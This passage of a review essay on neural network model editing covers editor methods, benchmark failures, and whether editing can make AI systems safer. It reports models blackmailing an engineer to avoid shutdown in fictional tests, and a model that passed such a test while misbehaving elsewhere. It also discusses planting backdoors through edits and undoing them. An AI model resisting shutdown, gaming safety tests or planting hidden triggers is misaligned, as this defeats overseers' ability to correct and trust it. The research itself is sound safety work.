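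Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *EMSEdit*, found that two recent editor networks, including RLEdit, performed poorly when trained on few examples. Their remedy included taking more than one gradient step per edit, as Editable Training had done before MEND reduced the number to one. Two steps worked best overall, and taking many more made the edited model collapse.

Li and colleagues also replaced the locality loss, the main part of the 2020 objective that MEND had kept, with a penalty on the size of the parameter change. The locality loss compares predictions before and after each edit, which requires running the language model twice and took 29 to 43 per cent of the training time. De Cao and colleagues had argued that size penalties do little to protect a model's other answers, yet EMSEdit outperformed earlier editors on three models with 6 to 9 billion parameters. The earlier evidence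 against size penalties came from fine-tuning on individual corrections, so they may work better when used to train an editor network over many edits.

### Plain fine-tuning returns

All these methods rest on the assumption that ordinary fine-tuning edits models poorly. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, argue that earlier researchers had used it badly. When those researchers tested fine-tuning for comparison, they usually trained the model on one correction until it had memorised it and then moved on to the next, so later corrections overwrote earlier ones. Fine-tuning normally goes through the whole set of examples repeatedly, in small batches.

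With 1,000 corrections to LLaMA-3-8B, changing only the order raised the success of a common form of fine-tuning from 75.3 to 99.7 per cent on the edited questions, and from 67.2 to 91.8 per cent on rephrasings. For another form, success on the edited questions rose from 3.8 to 90.5 per cent. Training in batches then reduced the damage to the model's general abilities, but made corrections carry over to rephrasings somewhat less well. The last improvement restricted the changes to a well-chosen layer or part of one. The resulting editor beat the best specialised editors by about 34 per cent on average, and it handled 100,000 edits and models with up to 72 billion parameters.

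This weakens the case for advance preparation when there are many corrections to make. It is less relevant to the task Sinitsin and colleagues set themselves, which was to fix a single mistake quickly. Order does not matter when there is only one correction, so the main fault that Yang and colleagues identified cannot explain why fine-tuning did so much worse than Editable Training on Wikitext. A better choice of layer might still have narrowed the gap. Yang and colleagues' method also has to retrain on the accumulated corrections whenever a new one arrives, or wait for several to build up.

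### Preparing networks for AI agents to edit

Built-in editability reappeared in November 2026 with a new kind of editor, a language model. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) let language models edit image classifiers without gradient descent. The language model could inspect a classifier's weights and signals, change weights up to eight times and check the results on a few pictures. Typical tasks were moving one species of bird to a different class and stopping the classifier from confusing two classes.

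Ropinski and Kranz's method, Edit-Ready Training, keeps the three-part objective of 2020 but changes the edit practised during training. In trial runs, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly changed the last layer, using the features that differed most between the pictures to correct and the others. Edit-Ready Training makes simple edits of this kind while the classifier learns. They compared it with a version of Editable Training whose practice edits are gradient steps on the last layer only.

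They scored each edit by the share of targeted pictures it corrected minus the share of other pictures it disturbed. With GPT-6 Astra as the editor, the average score was 0.63 for ordinary classifiers, 0.71 after Editable Training and 0.74 after Edit-Ready Training. With Claude Opus 5.5, the scores were 0.60, 0.68 and 0.72. Edit-Ready Training's lead over Editable Training was not statistically significant with either editor.

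Editable Training helped editors it was not designed for. In one of the hardest settings, Claude Opus 5.5 had to make weight changes about five times larger in an ordinary classifier than in one prepared with Editable Training. This fits Sinitsin and colleagues' guess that the training changes a network's features.

The benefit of Editable Training depended heavily on the task. It raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 0.33 to 0.79 for relabelling birds in a vision transformer, an image network built like a language model. When the task was to correct misclassified sketches with the same type of network, which was already easy to edit, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Even after this preparation, the edits lowered the classifiers' overall accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points. Ropinski and Kranz recommend trying a few edits on an ordinary network first to see whether preparation is worthwhile.

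## Can editing single mistakes make AI systems safer?

Sinitsin and colleagues wrote about errors that lose money, damage reputations or kill people, and suggested using Editable Training to patch a network's weaknesses against adversarial examples, including inputs designed to fool it. Their paper does not discuss alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, but later researchers made that connection. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) suggest that editing could adapt a model's moral judgements with less computation and human feedback than the usual training, and without side effects elsewhere.

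Neither paper sets out the wider safety argument in full, but a reconstruction is simple. Mistakes are inevitable, so safety depends on correcting each one quickly, and editing is a quick way to do so. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Someone notices the fault and knows what the model should have done.
2. The edit corrects every case of the fault and changes nothing else.
3. The model still works after many edits.
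4. People use the power to edit for corrections.

### Noticing the fault

The first premise is easiest to meet when a model mislabels a photograph. Anyone can see that the picture shows a bird, and only one label is right. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers cannot detect every failure during training, so both developers and users need a way to correct a model afterwards. When a system is widely used, many people may also come across its mistakes.

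Some faults appear only in situations that users seldom create. In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace the fault in Claude 4 mainly to its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat conversations and did not prepare the model to act on its own with software tools. Even after improving the training, they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios that their tests do not cover.

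A fault like this also has no single right output. An editor needs a desired answer, but many replies to the engineer would be acceptable. Kutasov and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they selected example responses for training. Examples chosen by a model that predicts human preferences worked worse than examples that another model had only checked for misbehaviour. They think the preference model, like Claude, was a poor judge of what was appropriate in that setting. An editor would have the same problem if its desired answers came from such a judge.

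Even a factual edit can have unclear consequences. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) imagine editing a model to state that Reggie Miller, not Michael Jordan, won basketball's 1998 most valuable player award. They ask whether the model should also conclude that Jordan's team never reached the finals that year. Ripa and Davies note that there is no consensus on the right framework for moral judgements.

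### Correcting every case of the fault

An edit has to work when people use the model normally, but most published tests had been easier than normal use. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, collected 19,249 questions from three standard datasets and used editing methods to correct the ones that a model had got wrong. At each step of the usual test, the edited model receives the correct answer up to that point, and the researchers cut its output to the length of the correct answer. When Llama-2-7B had to write its answers unaided, six editing methods succeeded on average 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 96 per cent in the usual test. Unaided success ranged from 61.1 per cent for a form of fine-tuning to 1.2 per cent for GRACE, which stores corrections outside the original weights, with ROME at 58.5 per cent and MEND at 33.3.

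The edited models often gave the right answer and then kept generating text. One correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics but repeated the name several times. In a test on Llama-3-8B, ROME succeeded 78.3 per cent of the time when the researchers cut the answer to the right length and 55.6 per cent when they let the model finish. Some of the failures therefore occurred because the model didn't stop after giving the fact it had learned, though a user would still see a wrong or garbled answer.

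Liu, Xu and colleagues tested whether an edit changes what a model treats as true or only ties a name to a new word in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025). They used nine editors, all of ROME's locate-and-edit type, to make 2,000 edits on each of four datasets. One edit changed the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The model then had to complete the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", for which "English" is now a wrong answer. On three of the datasets, Llama-3-8B still gave the edited answer to such prompts 52 to 89 per cent of the time.

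On the fourth dataset it did so only 4 to 8 per cent of the time, although the paper describes a collapse on all four. But even there, "not" had little effect in some edits. After the researchers edited the model with the negated statement, 34 to 56 per cent of the time it gave the answer that the statement had ruled out.

Language models have trouble with negation even without editing. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models give the same answer when a question is negated in 37 to 71 per cent of cases. For example, they may answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. Liu and colleagues used different questions, so the figures are not directly comparable, but editing probably does not cause all the failures.

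Liu and colleagues also ran a test without negation, asking Qwen2.5-7B whether each edited statement was true or false. On a dataset of invented facts, the nine editors had succeeded 65 to 94 per cent of the time by the ordinary measure, but the model answered "true" for the new statements only 27 to 37 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model often seems to have kept the old fact for this kind of question. Liu and colleagues did not test Editable Training, but its edit loss also rewards only the new answer to the edited input, and nothing in its objective trains the network to recognise when that answer would be wrong.

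A correction should also change the answers that follow from it. If an edit changes who a model says is the UK prime minister, its answer to "Who is married to the UK prime minister?" has to change too. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that editing methods often succeeded on the edited fact but did substantially worse on questions that needed several steps of reasoning. The gap was larger in smaller models.

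One remedy is to edit related facts together. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) tests this on 200 chains of two to four facts in Llama-3-8B. Its method scored 9.4 per cent higher than the best rival on average, and its lead grew from 6.3 per cent for two-step questions to 15.8 per cent for four-step ones. The score only required the new answer to be more probable than the old one. The editing methods also received the other changed facts in each chain, which in practice someone would have to work out beforehand. Another remedy is to teach a fact through background stories. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports that models apply facts taught this way to related questions better than facts taught as isolated statements.

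Ripa and Davies tested edits to moral judgements instead of facts, mainly in GPT2-XL, an older and fairly small model. Each edit changed the word that completes a short sentence about an action, so that cheating on an exam, for example, might illustrate "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". They chose unconventional judgements as a harder test, because models already produce conventional ones.

| Editor | Edited sentence | Reworded verb | Reworded action |
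|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The figures are average success rates over 1,200 edits. ROME nearly always changed how the model completed the exact sentence, but the change usually disappeared when the researchers described the same action in other words, probably because ROME stores the new judgement under the original description. LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, carried over to other wordings much better. Ripa and Davies found almost no effect on other judgements but consider their check limited. The test also measures only how a model completes a sentence, and a model that describes cheating differently may not behave differently when a student asks for help cheating.

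Studies of training provide better evidence about behaviour than studies of editing. Kutasov and colleagues started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that misbehaved in 22 per cent of their fictional dilemmas. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well only reduced the rate to 15 per cent. When the example responses also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1 per cent.

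Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received training of this kind, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic had used newer methods. Training on conversations in which the model advised a user about an ethical dilemma matched the improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and also improved the results of a broader audit. If thousands of examples can improve a test score without fixing the underlying fault, a single edit probably can too.

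### Many corrections in one model

The 2020 tests covered only short sequences of edits. Yang, Sun and colleagues applied 1,000 edits one after another to each of three models. Average success in free generation fell to about 9 per cent. The best editor, a form of fine-tuning, reached 40.5 per cent. The models' average score for keeping unrelated answers intact was 21 per cent. GRACE preserved those answers perfectly, but its corrections almost never worked.

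Nishi and colleagues offer an explanation for such damage. They trained a small language model on an invented world of 2,048 entities arranged in rings, so that each entity had fixed neighbours. The model's internal signals came to mirror the rings. Editing one fact with ROME distorted this arrangement and sometimes destroyed it, and the damage grew with the distance between the entity's old and new neighbour. They call this representation shattering and found a similar effect in how larger pre-trained models represent the days of the week. A correction that conflicts with much of what a model has learned may therefore do more harm than one whose new answer is close to the old one.

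Some recent editors avoid the collapse. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, attribute this stability to a step they call lifelong normalisation. The editor tracks the average and spread of the gradients from all edits so far, then subtracts the average from each new gradient and divides the result by the spread. Subtracting the average removes the part of the gradient that the edits share, which would otherwise build up in one direction. The rest is mostly specific to the new correction, so successive changes interfere less and stay limited in size.

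After 20,000 edits to Mistral-7B, made in groups of 100, MEMIT scored zero on the edited questions in one common dataset and MEND scored 3.3 per cent. UltraEdit, which uses normalisation, scored 85.3 per cent, and Ma and colleagues' own editor, StableEdit, scored 87.4 per cent. On another dataset, removing the normalisation reduced StableEdit's score from 78.9 to 39.1 per cent, almost exactly the unedited model's score. With normalisation, early edits made later ones more successful by improving the editor's estimates of the average and spread.

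Llama-3-8B scored close to its original level on five tests of general language ability through 30,000 edits with StableEdit. After 500,000 edits, it still answered 72.4 per cent of the edited questions correctly, and the longest sequence in the study was 2 million edits. These results rebut much of the objection that many edits must ruin a model.

These results don't settle whether a model's other behaviour stays the same. On unrelated questions, Mistral-7B scored 48.1 per cent before the 20,000 edits and 50.3 per cent afterwards. Like drawdown, this is a net figure, so gains on some questions can hide new mistakes on others. The general tests covered tasks such as recognising sentiment and paraphrases, but didn't check whether a model still refuses dangerous requests.

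### Editing for harm, and undoing it

An editor that corrects a model with little computation and few side effects can corrupt it just as easily, leaving few visible signs. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, warn that people could use editing to plant misinformation, bias or backdoors, which are hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) reports that edits to agents built on language models could also change their behaviour in one scenario or shift their overall moral alignment, towards either benevolence or harm. Edits carry over poorly to multi-step reasoning, which limits misuse as well as correction, but a planted answer to one important question may still do enough harm to matter.

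Youssef and colleagues developed EditScope, a method for identifying the answer an edit inserted when only the edited model is available. It retrains part of the model so that, given a fixed, meaningless input, the model uses the edited weights to produce the inserted answer. After training on 600 known edits made with ROME, EditScope identified the new answer in other edits with 91 to 99 per cent accuracy, depending on the model. It was nearly as accurate on types of fact absent from its training.

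They also reversed edits without knowing what the edits had changed. A singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size. A ROME edit adds one rank-one piece, which tends to show up among the largest because it has to be strong enough to override the old answer. Deleting the 11 largest pieces restored GPT2-XL's original answer for 94 per cent of edits. The best result for Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model, was 63 per cent. After the researchers removed its 15 largest pieces, the planted answer still came up in about a quarter of cases.

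A developer who has kept the original weights can restore them, so tools for reversing edits matter most to people who get a model from someone else. Reversal could remove a safety correction as easily as a malicious edit. Editable Training allows gradient descent to spread an edit over several layers, which may leave a less compact trace than a ROME edit and make the change harder to reverse in this way.

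Developers who publish a model's weights may prefer a model that resists changes. In principle, the two-level structure of Editable Training could serve this opposite aim. Training would practise a harmful edit on a copy of the model, as before, but then adjust the original so that the edit fails:

Obj(θ) = L_base(θ) − c · L_harm(θ′)

L_harm is the loss that an attacker would try to reduce, measured after the practice edit, so the minus sign trains the model to keep it high. L_base preserves ordinary performance, and *c* sets the balance between the two. It would be hard to make the model resist edits that differ from the practised ones, and the same resistance might obstruct the developer's own corrections. A network trained to be easy to edit has the reverse problem. Editable Training uses practice edits towards random answers, which prepare the network for wrong answers as well as right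 ones, and anyone with access to the weights could exploit that.

### Editing until the next retraining

Supporters of editing can accept most of these objections and still defend it as a stopgap. An edit takes far less time than retraining, and it has to block only the reported mistake and its likely variations until a retrained model is ready. Few edits would accumulate, because each retrained model would start without them. The edit still needs testing in normal use, since a correction that works only in an artificial test would not protect anyone.

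This defence works best for narrow faults. Kutasov and colleagues think it makes sense to train directly against a specific jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. Facebook's mistranslation of "good morning" was a similarly narrow problem. The right answer was known, and there was good reason not to wait for retraining.

Blackmail in a fictional test is different, because Kutasov and colleagues regard it as a sign of a much broader failure. They warn that training against such a test makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. An edit that suppressed the blackmail could have the same effect. Developers who used one as a stopgap would have to check the model on unrelated scenarios and keep looking for the cause even after the model passed the original test.
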